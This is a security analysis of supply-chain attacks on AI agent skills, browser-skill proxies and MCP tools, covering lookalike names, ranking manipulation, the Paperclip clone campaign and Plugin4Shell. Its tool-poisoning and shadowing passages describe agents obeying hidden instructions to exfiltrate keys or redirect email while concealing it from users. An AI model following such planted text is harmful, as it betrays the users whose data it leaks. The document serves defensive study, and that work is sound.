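For most browser skills, the website's name doesn't show who wrote the skill. Browserbase published the Craigslist skill on Browse.sh, and Craigslist had no part in it. A registry could require proof that the publisher controls the website, but it would then lose nearly all its browser skills. A verified publisher name therefore usually identifies the outsider who wrote the skill. That helps if the outsider has a reputation to lose, and it lets the registry remove everything else from the same publisher if one skill turns out to be harmful.

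An attacker can also take over a name that users already trust. The security company AIR claims to have found 925 skills in active use that were hijacked from their original maintainers, and says they reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). A namespace check doesn't detect this kind of takeover, because the skill still comes from the right address.

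### Lookalike names

In February 2026, a user called zaycv published a skill named `clawhub` on ClawHub. It posed as the marketplace's official tool for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the skill was gone by 3 February, but a variant named `clawdhub1` was still active and had nearly 100 installations.

A registry can compare each new name with existing ones and hold back those that differ by only a letter or a digit. This would probably have caught `clawdhub1`. A name like `browser-use-headless`, which an attacker used in July to imitate Browser Use, is much harder to judge. A "headless" browser is one that runs without a visible window, so the name looks like a legitimate add-on. A rule strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate add-ons.

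Attackers can also reserve names before they need them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone was apparently keeping for future attacks. Scanning an empty package finds nothing, so the registry would have to detect the pattern of registrations or check the package again when someone adds content.

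### How an unverified skill can outrank a verified one

The table applies Unbrowse's ranking formula to an honest coffee skill and an unverified rival, using invented values.

| | Weight | Honest skill | Rival | Rival after rewriting its description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Reliability | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Freshness | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
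| Verification | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total score | | 0.815 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The legitimate skill initially ranks slightly above its rival. Once the rival's description fully matches the query, the rival ranks first, even though it is less reliable and unverified.

Freshness also helps the rival. The honest skill's freshness value of 0.40 means it was last updated 45 days ago. Its author may have had no reason to change a working skill, but an attacker can make a small edit every day. With these values, the rewritten rival outranks the honest skill once the honest one has gone 40 days without an update.

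Verification adds 0.15 to the honest skill's score, but the attacker's skill might get it too. The automatic check that Tham and colleagues describe covers only the layout of a response, so a harmful skill that returns the correct data could pass. The rewritten rival would then score 0.97.

The ranking directly affects users because, if the index has a suitable skill, Unbrowse installs and runs it without asking the user to pick from a list. On skills.sh, by contrast, a person can look at the publisher's name before installing anything.

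Browser-skill catalogues cover only some websites, so an attacker could publish the first skill for a site such as a small coffee shop's and have no rivals in the rankings. This is probably easier than outranking an established skill, though fewer people would look for the new skill.

### Search results and added text

The best measurements of ranking attacks come from *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, a May 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Maryland. The researchers used 100 general skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories, including email, travel and tax.

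Many registries search by embedding. A model turns the query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, and the registry ranks skills by how close their numbers are to the query's. The researchers had a small language model suggest words to append to a skill, and kept those that brought the skill closer to a query such as "travel". They stopped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1% of the length of an average SKILL.md. For one travel skill, the added text was a string of loosely related nouns.

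With OpenAI's embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases, and the score rose by an average of 16%. These figures compare two versions of the same skill and don't measure how often the altered version came first in searches.

The researchers also ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category. It reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. An average skill in a list of 20 would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time. So the attack made a top-three ranking nearly four times as likely, but a top-ten ranking only about 1.6 times as likely.

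The attacker also needs to know which embedding model the registry uses. When the researchers used the same method to tune the added words on a different model, the altered skills reached the top ten about 50% of the time and the top three 14% to 18% of the time, roughly what chance would give. A method that used the other model's internal workings got about 60% into the top ten.

A registry can look for text that adds nothing to the instructions, or leave the body of the file out of the search. Neither would stop an attacker from writing a fluent description that closely matches what people search for. Honest authors write such descriptions too, so the registry can't treat a good match as evidence of an attack.

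### Inflated downloads

Some registries also count popularity. The Maryland researchers tested their altered skills with a ranking modelled on ClawHub's:

score = match with the query's words + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

When the researchers gave the attacker 579 downloads, the average for a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, the altered skills beat the baseline 74% of the time. They also tried starting from zero downloads, with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub as the comparison. The altered skills won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after an hour, presumably because the real skills had begun to collect downloads.

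The logarithm in the formula stops a very popular skill from dominating every search, but it also means that the first few downloads raise the score the most. Going from 0 to 9 downloads adds as much as going from 99 to 999. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by giving a new skill nine fake downloads, which would look like normal interest from a few early users.

The registry could count only one download per account, ignore downloads from new accounts or look for bursts of downloads from the same network. These checks reduce privacy or convenience somewhat for honest users, since many people install skills without an account. They also don't show whether someone who really downloaded a skill read it first.

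### False votes

Votes and success reports seem harder to fake than downloads because they're supposed to come from agents that used the skill. Unbrowse bases its reliability scores on whether runs succeed or fail. Tham and colleagues propose signed feedback, which would make it harder for one person to pose as many users, but they hadn't built it when they wrote the paper.

They don't give the exact formula for reliability. Suppose it is the share of runs that succeed, and that both skills in the table have had 100 runs. In the original comparison, the honest skill leads by 0.815 to 0.80. The attacker can overtake it in two ways:

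- Report 101 false successes for the rival, which raises its reliability from 0.90 to just over 0.95.
- Report six false failures for the honest skill, which lowers its reliability from 0.95 to just under 0.90.

Attacking the honest skill takes far fewer reports. The number needed grows as the skill becomes more popular, and an attacker would need 556 false failures if the skill had 10,000 runs. Most browser skills probably have far fewer runs.

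Unbrowse's installation fee of at most $0.02 would do little to discourage this. Tham and colleagues also list rate limits and reputation requirements among their protections, but they don't specify the limits, so it's hard to tell how many false reports would get through.

Browser Use's voting system may have a similar weakness. If the score is votes for minus votes against, four hostile votes could push a legitimate new skill below the −3 threshold and remove it, and an attacker could then offer a replacement. Browserless checks for rigged success reports to counter this kind of attack.

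The coffee skill that copies the customer's address would also earn genuine positive votes. These would help the attacker more than fake votes, because no fraud check should remove them.

### How an agent chooses between similar skills

The Maryland researchers also tested how descriptions affect the agent's choice between two skills that do the same thing. In each pair, they added one sentence to one skill's description, exaggerating what the skill could do, telling the agent to prefer it, or claiming that it was well maintained or secure.

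Across four models, the agent chose the skill with the added sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the sentence had made no difference. Sentences that exaggerated the skill's abilities or gave direct instructions worked best. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, chose the altered skill more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 also chose it more than half the time.

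Each model made 2,000 choices, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent had only two options, and one was a copy of the other. A real search returns a longer list of skills that differ in more important ways, and several of their authors may have made the same boasts. We also can't multiply the 77.6% by the 80% from the ranking test to get an attack's chance of success, because the researchers ran the tests separately with different changes to the text.

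A registry can't easily verify a claim such as "this is the most reliable coffee skill". It could write the descriptions itself, or show the agent facts that the publisher doesn't directly control, such as the account's age and the number of confirmed successes. An attacker could still manipulate these facts by waiting for an account to age and submitting false reports.

### The clones on skills.sh

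In July 2026, an attacker combined a lookalike name, a rising install count and a late change of contents. The target was Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own set of skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

1. On 2 July, the attacker registered a lookalike domain and copied Paperclip's whole source repository from `paperclipai` to a new GitHub organisation, `getpaperclipai`.
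2. By 5 July, the cloned skills were on skills.sh, and one of them showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the real ones.
3. On 6 July, the attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the repository.
4. On 11 July, they added a setup document to the skills. It told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. The skills were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills that day.
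5. Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

A reviewer who called the skills harmless on 5 July would have been right. The harmful versions kept the same names, so the registry gave them the earlier versions' install counts and rankings. A registry could instead show how many people have installed the current version, which would reset the count to zero for harmful and legitimate updates alike.

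The attacker also made the harmful instruction hard to find. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and pointed the agent to the setup document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the set pointed the agent to the first skill, which led to the setup document. Someone who read only the SKILL.md of a planning skill would have seen no harmful command.

The same attacker imitated Browser Use with a skill containing instructions to install `browser-use-headless`, a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Other researchers identified the package in less than two hours and a second one from the attacker within an hour, but the harmful skills on skills.sh lasted 22 days. This may be partly because the packages contained the password-stealing code itself, which people who monitor PyPI know how to recognise, while the skills contained a few lines of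 setup instructions.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, the install counts for the cloned Paperclip skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people this represents, but the number of victims is probably far lower.

The total adds together several skills from the same repository. Six were on the trending list in July, and Zenity saw counts of nearly 300,000 for individual skills. If everyone installed all six together, 1.7 million installs would mean about 283,000 installations of the set. The counter also doesn't identify users, so one person who installed the set on three computers could account for 18 installs. Automated systems that set up a fresh machine for each job could account for many more.

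People who installed the skills before 11 July got clean files, so they would have been at risk only if they later updated the skills or used the attacker's copy of Paperclip. People who installed the harmful version still had to reach the setup document before the agent would see the command. Someone who already had Paperclip running might never have reached it.

The attacker might also have inflated the install counts. It seems odd that a copy by an unknown publisher had 2,264 installs after three days. However, Zenity doesn't report any evidence of fake installs, and people could have installed the skills because they mistook them for the real ones.

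The number of victims could still be large. Removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove it from users' machines, and Zenity warns that copies may remain in other catalogues. From 30 July, installing the attacker's copy of Paperclip ran the harmful code automatically, so the agent no longer had to follow the instruction to download it. Anyone who ran that code needs to delete the skill and replace their passwords and keys.

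### A skill that stays the same while its instructions change

The Paperclip clones became harmful when the attacker changed the files. An attacker can also make a skill harmful without changing its files, by changing a web page that the agent reads when following the skill's instructions.

AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for building web pages, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. The skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on a website AIR controlled. During the review, the link led to genuine documentation. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address. AIR, which was about to launch its own skill marketplace, claims the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

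Regardless of how many agents read the linked page, even a perfect review could have approved the skill, because the page could change between the review and the day the agents read it. The registry could ban links to outside instructions, but this would be awkward for browser skills, whose purpose is to send an agent to outside websites.

### What pins, hashes and signatures prove

To avoid unexpected changes, a user can pin a skill to one exact version. The pin usually contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, and with a modern method it is practically impossible to create a different file with the same hash. A publisher can also show approval of a file by signing its hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

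| Measure | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified namespace | The publisher controlled this account or domain when they published | Whether it is the publisher the user had in mind, and whether an attacker has taken over the account |
| Pin | Which version the user asked for | Whether the software delivered that version, and whether it is safe |
| Hash, once the software has checked it | The files are identical to the ones someone recorded earlier | Whether those files are safe, and anything the hash doesn't cover |
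| Valid signature | Someone with the private key approved these exact files | Whether that person is honest, and whether they are the key's rightful owner |

Pinning would have protected someone who installed the Paperclip clones on 5 July, because their copy would not have changed on 11 July. But it would have kept the harmful version in place for someone who first installed them on 12 July, so the protection depends on how well the pinned version was reviewed.

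Any signature from the attacker would have been valid, because the attacker did publish the clones. To reject it, the user's software would need to have the real Paperclip developers' key in advance. Checking against a known key works well for updates, where the software can require the same key as last time, but it is less useful for a first installation from a stranger.

None of these measures would have stopped AIR's demonstration. A hash of the skill covers the setup page's address, but not its text. The skill's author could also record a hash of that text, so that the agent stops if the page changes. That would work for a setup script, but not for Craigslist's search results, which change routinely.

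Recipes from a hosted server such as Browserless's are also difficult to pin, because the agent gets whatever text is current. The user's software could save a hash of the recipe and warn the user when the recipe changes. To keep using the old version, the user would also need a saved copy or a server that still supplies it.

### Where a package came from

Some registries record how a package was built as well as who published it, but these records can mislead people. For example, the Paperclip attacker published a second Python package from a public GitHub repository that contained a harmless-looking program. An automated process in the repository downloaded a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand, and published that file on PyPI. PyPI accepted it through OIDC, a system that lets GitHub confirm which process is publishing a package.

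GitHub's assurance could have been accurate, because the file did come from that repository's process. But someone who read the program in the repository would not have been reading the code in the package. To rule this out, a registry would have to build the package itself from the public source, or check that an independent build gives the same result.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning also fails if the agent doesn't check what it has installed. AIR found such a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, and published it in September 2026 under the name Plugin4Shell. The flaw affects plugins, which are add-ons that can include skills.

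Each agent requested the pinned version from the plugin's repository but didn't check that it received that version. An attacker who controlled the repository could make the request return different code, which the agent would run while its records still showed the approved hash. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so existing users could receive the attacker's code without doing anything.

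As AIR explains in *Plugin4Shell*, a marketplace can't fix this, because the missing check is in the agent. Help Net Security gives the position on 18 September 2026:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product instead of fixing it |

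GitHub replied that its service blocks the misleading names that the attack on Copilot needs, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR answered that Copilot can also install plugins from other services, some of which allow such names. So a Copilot user who installs plugins only from GitHub should be at much less risk than one who also uses a company's own server. Google has told Gemini CLI users to move to its newer product, Antigravity.

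Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, also uses pinned installations. It isn't one of the four agents in AIR's disclosure, but that doesn't show it checks the files it receives. The value of pinning in any agent depends on whether the agent compares the hashes after the download and refuses to run the plugin if they don't match.

### What lies underneath a pinned server

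Even a correctly checked pin may cover only part of the software. MCP servers, including those that supply browser tools, usually depend on dozens of other packages. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight examined a server that its user had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of these packages, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including one that handles encryption (Help Net Security, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, 2026).

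The launcher pinned the server's own version but ignored the project's lockfile, which listed exact versions of its dependencies. Whenever it rebuilt the installation, it selected the dependencies again from the public registry. An attacker who took over one dependency could have run code on the user's machine without changing the server's release.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its own lab and two companies' catalogues. The recommended installation method for 23 of them had the same kind of weakness. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the problem is common.

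Corelight then pinned five servers by installing every package from a list of exact versions and hashes and turning off update checks. The servers started 457 times in the next two weeks, and the packages matched the list every time. So complete pinning is practical, at least for a company with someone to set it up.

### Deciding when to update

A frozen installation also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 packages were already older than the versions an ordinary installation would have used. Someone who never updates the coffee skill is safe from a harmful new version, but the skill may press the wrong button after the shop redesigns its site.

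A user could wait before accepting each update, hoping that someone else discovers any attack first. In October 2026, malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available on the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, for about 11 hours, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*. These were versions of an editor extension rather than a skill, but a one-day delay would have avoided them. The same delay would have given little protection against the Paperclip clones, which stayed harmful for 22 days. Waiting a day also leaves the user exposed for longer when an update fixes a serious flaw.

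For a text-only browser skill, it may be better to compare the new version with the old before accepting it. A typical repair to the Craigslist skill might change only a few of its 217 lines. A reader would have a good chance of noticing a new web address or delivery step, but might not know whether a different button is a repair or an attack. The comparison has to include every file the skill can send the agent to, because the harmful command in the Paperclip clones was in a separate setup document.

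## Proxies that add tools while an agent browses

Pinning usually applies to a file on the user's machine, but a proxy such as MoltBrowser doesn't leave one there. It fetches tools written by strangers each time the agent opens a page, so the agent may use a tool written only hours earlier.

### A page visit with MoltBrowser

Joakim Sælemyr makes both MoltBrowser and WebMCP Hub, the shared collection that supplies its tools. MoltBrowser comes as a command-line program for coding agents and as an MCP server for applications such as Claude Desktop. The MCP server starts Playwright and sits between it and the agent. If the agent's task is to like a friend's post on X, the visit goes roughly like this:

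1. The agent asks to open X. The proxy passes the request to Playwright, which loads the page.
2. The proxy asks WebMCP Hub for tools that match the domain and address.
3. The proxy adds the names and inputs of those tools to its reply about the page. The README's demonstration on X lists seven tools, including `like-post` and `fill-post-text`, with a short description of each. This is where strangers' text reaches the model.
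4. The model chooses `like-post` and supplies some words from the friend's post so that the tool can find it.
5. The proxy takes the instructions stored under that name, turns them into Playwright code and runs the code in the browser. This is where strangers' data becomes an action in the user's account.
6. The proxy returns the result to the model. If the tool's job was to extract something from the page, the result may contain more text from strangers, such as other people's posts.

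If the hub has no tools for a site, the agent uses Playwright's ordinary tools for clicking and typing.

### What the model reads and what the proxy runs

The model receives a tool's name, description and inputs in step 3, but not the stored instructions that the proxy runs in step 5. In the discussion thread *WebMCP proxy to MCP Server?*, started by Enrico T (2026), Sælemyr described these instructions as mostly page selectors and the actions to take on them, such as filling in a form or clicking a button.

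A contributor could therefore describe `like-post` as a tool for liking posts but point its selector at the repost button. The agent would then repost whatever it meant to like. This attack involves no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would still make the call. In the README's demonstration, the tool returns a single line reporting success, so the agent would have to look at the page again to notice the mistake.

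Selectors and clicks are less dangerous than the scripts in some agent skills, which can read any file the user can. MoltBrowser also blocks access to files outside the agent's working folder by default. But a few clicks in a logged-in browser can publish a post or place an order.

The translation in step 5 also needs care, because Playwright's tool for running code accepts any function that works on the page. The proxy must treat a contributor's text strictly as data when it builds that function. Otherwise, a contributor could insert their own code. There is no public report of such a flaw in MoltBrowser, and Sælemyr has published the code, so a programmer could check.

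Approving community tools one by one is also hard for users. The agent runs all of them through a general tool named `hub_execute`, so an application that asks for permission by tool name may not distinguish searching GitHub from posting on X. A user who clicks "always allow" during a search could also be allowing posts.

PolicyLayer's *hub_execute* rates the tool as high risk for much the same reason. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a customer's rules, suggests a limit of ten `hub_execute` calls per minute. The limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but a harmful tool can do damage in a single call.

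### Who can add or change a tool

In Sælemyr's plan for WebMCP Hub, an agent works out how to use an unfamiliar site and then uploads what it learned for the next agent. His example is GeoGrid, a daily geography game. He says browser automation tools either fail at it or take about three minutes, while an agent with the tools he uploaded finished in under ten seconds.

MoltBrowser gives the agent five tools, which create a set of tools for a site (a "config"), add a tool to an existing config, update a tool, delete a tool, and vote on a tool. According to *MoltBrowser-MCP*, all five need a key from a WebMCP Hub account, and the standard setup puts that key in the agent's settings.

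The restrictions on changing other people's work are only partly public. PolicyLayer's *contribute_delete-tool* quotes a definition that mentions the config's owner and someone connected with the tool, whom PolicyLayer takes to be its creator. If those can be different people, a careful owner's config for X could also contain a stranger's tool. PolicyLayer adds that a deletion can't be undone. The README doesn't specify who may update a tool or whether an agent can request an earlier version.

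Neither the README nor Sælemyr's posts mention any review before a new tool becomes available. The README describes the tools as "tested on real pages" but doesn't specify who tests them or how. Voting is the only quality control it describes. According to PolicyLayer's *contribute_vote-on-tool*, each user has one vote per tool and should vote for tools that work and against broken ones. As with other catalogues, a harmful tool that also does its job could receive many honest votes in its favour.

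An agent that holds a contributor's key could also spread an attack. If a page hijacked the agent with a prompt injection, the agent could upload a harmful tool or vote for one under its user's name, without the user noticing. Other agents would receive the tool when they opened the matching site, and text returned by the tool might hijack them in turn. This attack is hypothetical, but the agent already has every tool it would need. A user who only wants to use community tools would be safer without the publishing tools.

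### The browser extension and Browserless' recipes

WebMCP Hub's extension adds the same kind of tools to a person's own Chrome browser. According to the Chrome Web Store listing *WebMCP Hub*, the extension looks up the current page's domain in the hub and automatically registers any matching tools on the page, or does nothing if there are none.

Because the extension registers its tools through the browser's WebMCP interface, an agent might mistake them for the website's own tools. Chrome normally stops one website from seeing or using another's tools, but that protection wouldn't help here because the extension puts the stranger's tool on the page the user is visiting. The tool also works in the user's browser, where they may be logged in to everything they use.

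The developer says the extension doesn't collect or use personal data. The lookup presumably still sends the hub the domains a person visits, though it needn't send anything else about the page. A user can point the extension at a different hub, so a company could run its own with only the tools it has reviewed.

With Browserless, by contrast, the agent usually receives a whole recipe and carries it out itself. The Google Flights recipe gives a pattern for building a single web address. The agent loads that address, then runs a short script that reads the flight details from the page. Browserless says an agent without the recipe might need a dozen screenshots to get past the consent notice and the date picker. The model can read the script before running it, which it can't do with MoltBrowser, though it may not recognise a harmful one.

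| | MoltBrowser | WebMCP Hub extension | Browserless recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outside text arrives | When the agent opens a page | When the browser opens a page | When the agent asks for a recipe, or a trigger such as a cookie banner adds one |
| What the model can read beforehand | Name, description and inputs | Name, description and inputs | The recipe, including any script in it |
| What turns it into action | The proxy | The extension | The agent |
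| Published account of checks before sharing | None | None | Automated checks for safety and relevance |
| Browser | A local browser that keeps logins by default | The user's own Chrome | Browserless' hosted browser |

Browserless has the strongest review process, since a recipe must pass its checks before another customer's agent receives it, though customers have to trust that the checks work. WebMCP Hub users can read the code that fetches the tools, but there may be no checks on the tools.

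### Why there is no natural moment for review

Installing a skill is a deliberate step, at which a user can read the file, a company can scan it, and software can record a hash to compare with later versions. With a proxy, the user takes this step once, for the proxy itself. After that, an agent that opens 40 pages in a task may trigger 40 lookups, and nobody will stop to read the results of each.

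The blogger uniqueviolation describes a similar problem with general agent skills in *skillmd is an unsigned binary with*. Some users schedule their machine to download a fresh copy of a skill every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Someone who reads the skill every Monday checks only one of those copies, and an attacker who takes over the source needs to alter only one of the others.

Even a careful catalogue of MCP servers can miss tools that a server downloads while running. Docker, whose software packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, pins each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to an exact version of the source code. AI agents review incoming code changes, and labels distinguish verified servers from community ones. But a reviewed and pinned copy of MoltBrowser would still download whatever tools WebMCP Hub held that day, because those tools aren't part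 of its code.

A registry can instead restrict who supplies the tools. Nwankwo's *WebMCP Registry* introduces an index in which a website's owner submits the site's tools and proves control of the domain. A stranger could not publish tools for X there, but the index leaves out any site whose owner doesn't take part.

A proxy could also save each tool and ask the user to review changes, as software could do with hosted recipes. The hub would have to send complete definitions, including the selectors. The user would see a prompt for every new site, and some people would soon approve them all without reading, but a company could have an administrator review them instead.

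### How one tool's description affects another tool

A tool description from an outside source can do harm in step 3 even if the agent never calls the tool. Invariant Labs, a security company that Snyk later bought, demonstrated this in April 2025 in *MCP Security Notification*. It used the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions to the model in a tool description.

Invariant's first example was a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also included instructions for the model to read a private key from the user's machine, pass it as an extra input, and not mention this to the user. In the demonstration, Cursor's agent followed these instructions. The user saw a request to approve an addition, and the display hid most of the extra input.

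In a second experiment, an agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one. One of the malicious server's tool descriptions contained a false requirement that all email go to a particular address. The agent then used the trusted server to send the user's message to the attacker, which Invariant called shadowing. The email server worked correctly throughout, and its owner could not have prevented the attack, because the model reads the descriptions from every connected server together.

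A few days later, the same company demonstrated a delayed version of the attack using WhatsApp. A server offered a harmless tool that gave a daily fact, waited for the user to approve it, and then changed the tool's description. The new description made the agent send the user's message history to the attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

These demonstrations used general MCP servers. But a browser-skill proxy makes the setup easier for an attacker, because the user doesn't need to connect a malicious server. A tool for a coffee shop on WebMCP Hub could include a sentence about how the agent should send email. Any agent that had both MoltBrowser and an email tool would read that sentence when it opened the shop's page.

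### What agent developers have changed

Agent developers have responded mainly with warnings, approval prompts and labels. Under the MCP specification, applications should not trust a server's labels for its own tools unless they trust the server. Many applications skip the approval prompt when a tool is labeled read-only, meaning that it looks things up without changing anything.

Nous Research's Hermes agent lets users mark a server as untrusted to guard against dishonest labels. The *MCP Config Reference* recommends this for any server users don't fully control. It argues that a server with dishonest labels can at most avoid the approval prompt, without gaining extra access. But if the browser is already logged in, the existing access may be enough to place an order.

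Hermes also checks the read-only label when a connection expires during a call, and automatically repeats the call only if the tool has the label. A server that put the label on a checkout tool, perhaps by mistake, could therefore cause a second order.

These settings apply to servers and named tools, so they work poorly for MoltBrowser. Users may reasonably trust the server they installed, but its tools come from many contributors. `hub_execute` can run both a search and a post, so a single read-only label on it would be wrong for one of them.

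Cursor made a narrower change in July 2025 and now asks users to reapprove an MCP server's entry in the settings when the entry changes. The security company Check Point had found that Cursor kept trusting an approved entry after someone altered it. The entry specifies how to start or reach the server but doesn't contain its tool descriptions, so this fix alone wouldn't catch a description that changed on a remote server.

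Google warns developers of WebMCP tools that it's impossible to guarantee safety inside a language model (Chrome for Developers, 2026). It asks them to label tools that return material from other people, so that the agent can examine that material more carefully. The draft WebMCP standard has a function that lets a tool request the user's input while it runs.

These measures are useful to honest developers but do little to stop a malicious contributor, who chooses the labels and can leave out the question. Chrome for Developers also recommends keeping descriptions under 500 characters, but that is about 80 words, enough for a malicious instruction about where to send email.

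An agent could reduce shadowing by ignoring anything in a tool's description that concerns other tools, but legitimate descriptions sometimes need to mention them. For example, the description of a tool that filters hotel results may need to include an instruction to run the search tool first.

### Failures at other intermediaries

The four failures below occurred in other programs and services that sit between agents and their tools or models. None involved browser skills.

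The clearest attack was in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. The first 15 versions worked as described, but in September 2025 the publisher added a line that blind-copied every message, including any password resets and invoices, to an outside address.

Koi Security, which discovered the change, counted about 1,500 downloads per week. Assuming that a fifth of these represented active organisations, it guessed that around 300 organisations used the package and exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The true number could be much lower. The publisher removed the package from npm, the registry for JavaScript software, but installed copies kept forwarding mail. Users had to delete the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

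Smithery, a company that hosts other people's MCP servers, had a flaw in the system that builds them. Someone who submitted a server could choose which folder the system read, and Smithery didn't check that the folder belonged to the submission. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian used this flaw to read a credential from Smithery's machine. The credential gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers. An attacker could have run code on them and collected the keys that thousands of customers' agents sent to other services. Smithery fixed the flaw and replaced the credential within days of GitGuardian's report. GitGuardian found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

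The third failure was in mcp-remote, a bridge that connects applications to servers on other machines. When a server requires a login, it sends the bridge the address of a login page to open. JFrog, another security company, reported in July 2025 that a malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command. Only people who connected to a malicious or compromised server were at risk. People had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times, though many of those downloads would have been repeats. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, which affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15.

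The last case is a router, a service that passes an agent's requests on to a language model, often at a discount. A router can read everything the agent sends and change the model's reply. If the model returns a correct browser command to order coffee to the user's home, the router could replace the address before the command reaches the agent.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for malicious behavior. Nine routers (2.1%), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the model's answers. Two used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could miss such routers. Another 17 touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

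These figures count routers rather than customers, so they don't show how many people the nine affected. They also come from a market where buyers look for cheap or free access, and an established provider is probably much safer. No software update can fix the underlying problem, because model providers don't sign their answers in a way that lets an agent detect changes. The researchers tested partial protections in the agent, including a rule that blocks risky commands by default and a log for later investigation. Connecting directly to the model's provider avoids routers.

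| Where the failure occurred | Closest equivalent for browser skills |
|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, a tool package whose publisher turned malicious | The developer of a proxy or extension adds a harmful update |
| Smithery, a host with a flaw in its build system | An outsider breaks into the server that supplies the recipes |
| mcp-remote, a bridge that trusted a server's address too much | A proxy handles a contributor's data as code |
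| Routers that rewrote the model's answers | A service changes the agent's request before it reaches the browser |

### Whether anyone has attacked a browser-skill proxy

As of early October 2026, no one has publicly documented an attack through a browser-skill proxy, a tool-adding extension or a hosted browser recipe. The scenarios above involving MoltBrowser, WebMCP Hub and Browserless are inferences from how the makers describe their products.

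WebMCP Hub may lack such reports mostly because few people use it. ExtScope's *WebMCP Hub*, a page of statistics about the extension, shows 23 users in June 2026, six fewer than a month earlier. *MoltBrowser-MCP* has two followers on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software. An attacker would reach far more people through ClawHub or a popular package. Researchers also have little reason to look closely at such a small service, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that its tools are safe.

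Browserless presumably has many more users, but an outsider can't easily examine its recipes over time. Even a victim might struggle to show what happened, because the harmful tool or recipe could have changed since the agent used it. The agent's log would show this only if it included the text the agent received and the code that ran.

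## Checking skills before installation

A pre-installation check examines a skill's files and returns a warning or a pass, usually with reasons. A user installing the coffee-reordering skill would want to know whether it does anything else. Developers have tried four main approaches: matching the files against rules, having a language model read them, tracing data through the whole skill, and running the skill in isolation. Nearly all the tests below used general agent skills rather than browser skills specifically.

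### Pattern rules

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It lists each match with a severity and calculates a verdict from the matches. This is fast and gives the same answer every time, but simple rules can flag harmless words. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found rules that mistook unrelated uses of "ignore" for prompt injection.

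*SkillsMetric* describes a more elaborate scanner that also looks for odd-looking data, unusual combinations of software libraries, and code that reads a secret and then sends it out. It combines these signs into a score from 0 to 100 and flags skills that score 25 or higher. The researchers tested it on 2,000 real skills they treated as harmless and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 62% of the malicious skills. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 5% of the harmless ones, but a second set of results implies only about 1%.

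The 62% average combines very different results for different attacks. The scanner caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because a command that deletes a project folder looks much like one that deletes temporary files. It caught five of 12 prompt injections, and only because those five contained blocks of code. A scanner like this would probably miss a wrong delivery address written in plain English.

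The scanner flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real skills. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking commands for good reasons. The scan covered only the SKILL.md files, so it would have missed anything in a separate script.

### A language model as the reviewer

A language model can compare what a skill does with its purpose. The model receives the skill's files and a set of questions, and returns findings with explanations. It might flag a video summariser that reads the browser's cookies, but not a cookie-export tool that does the same.

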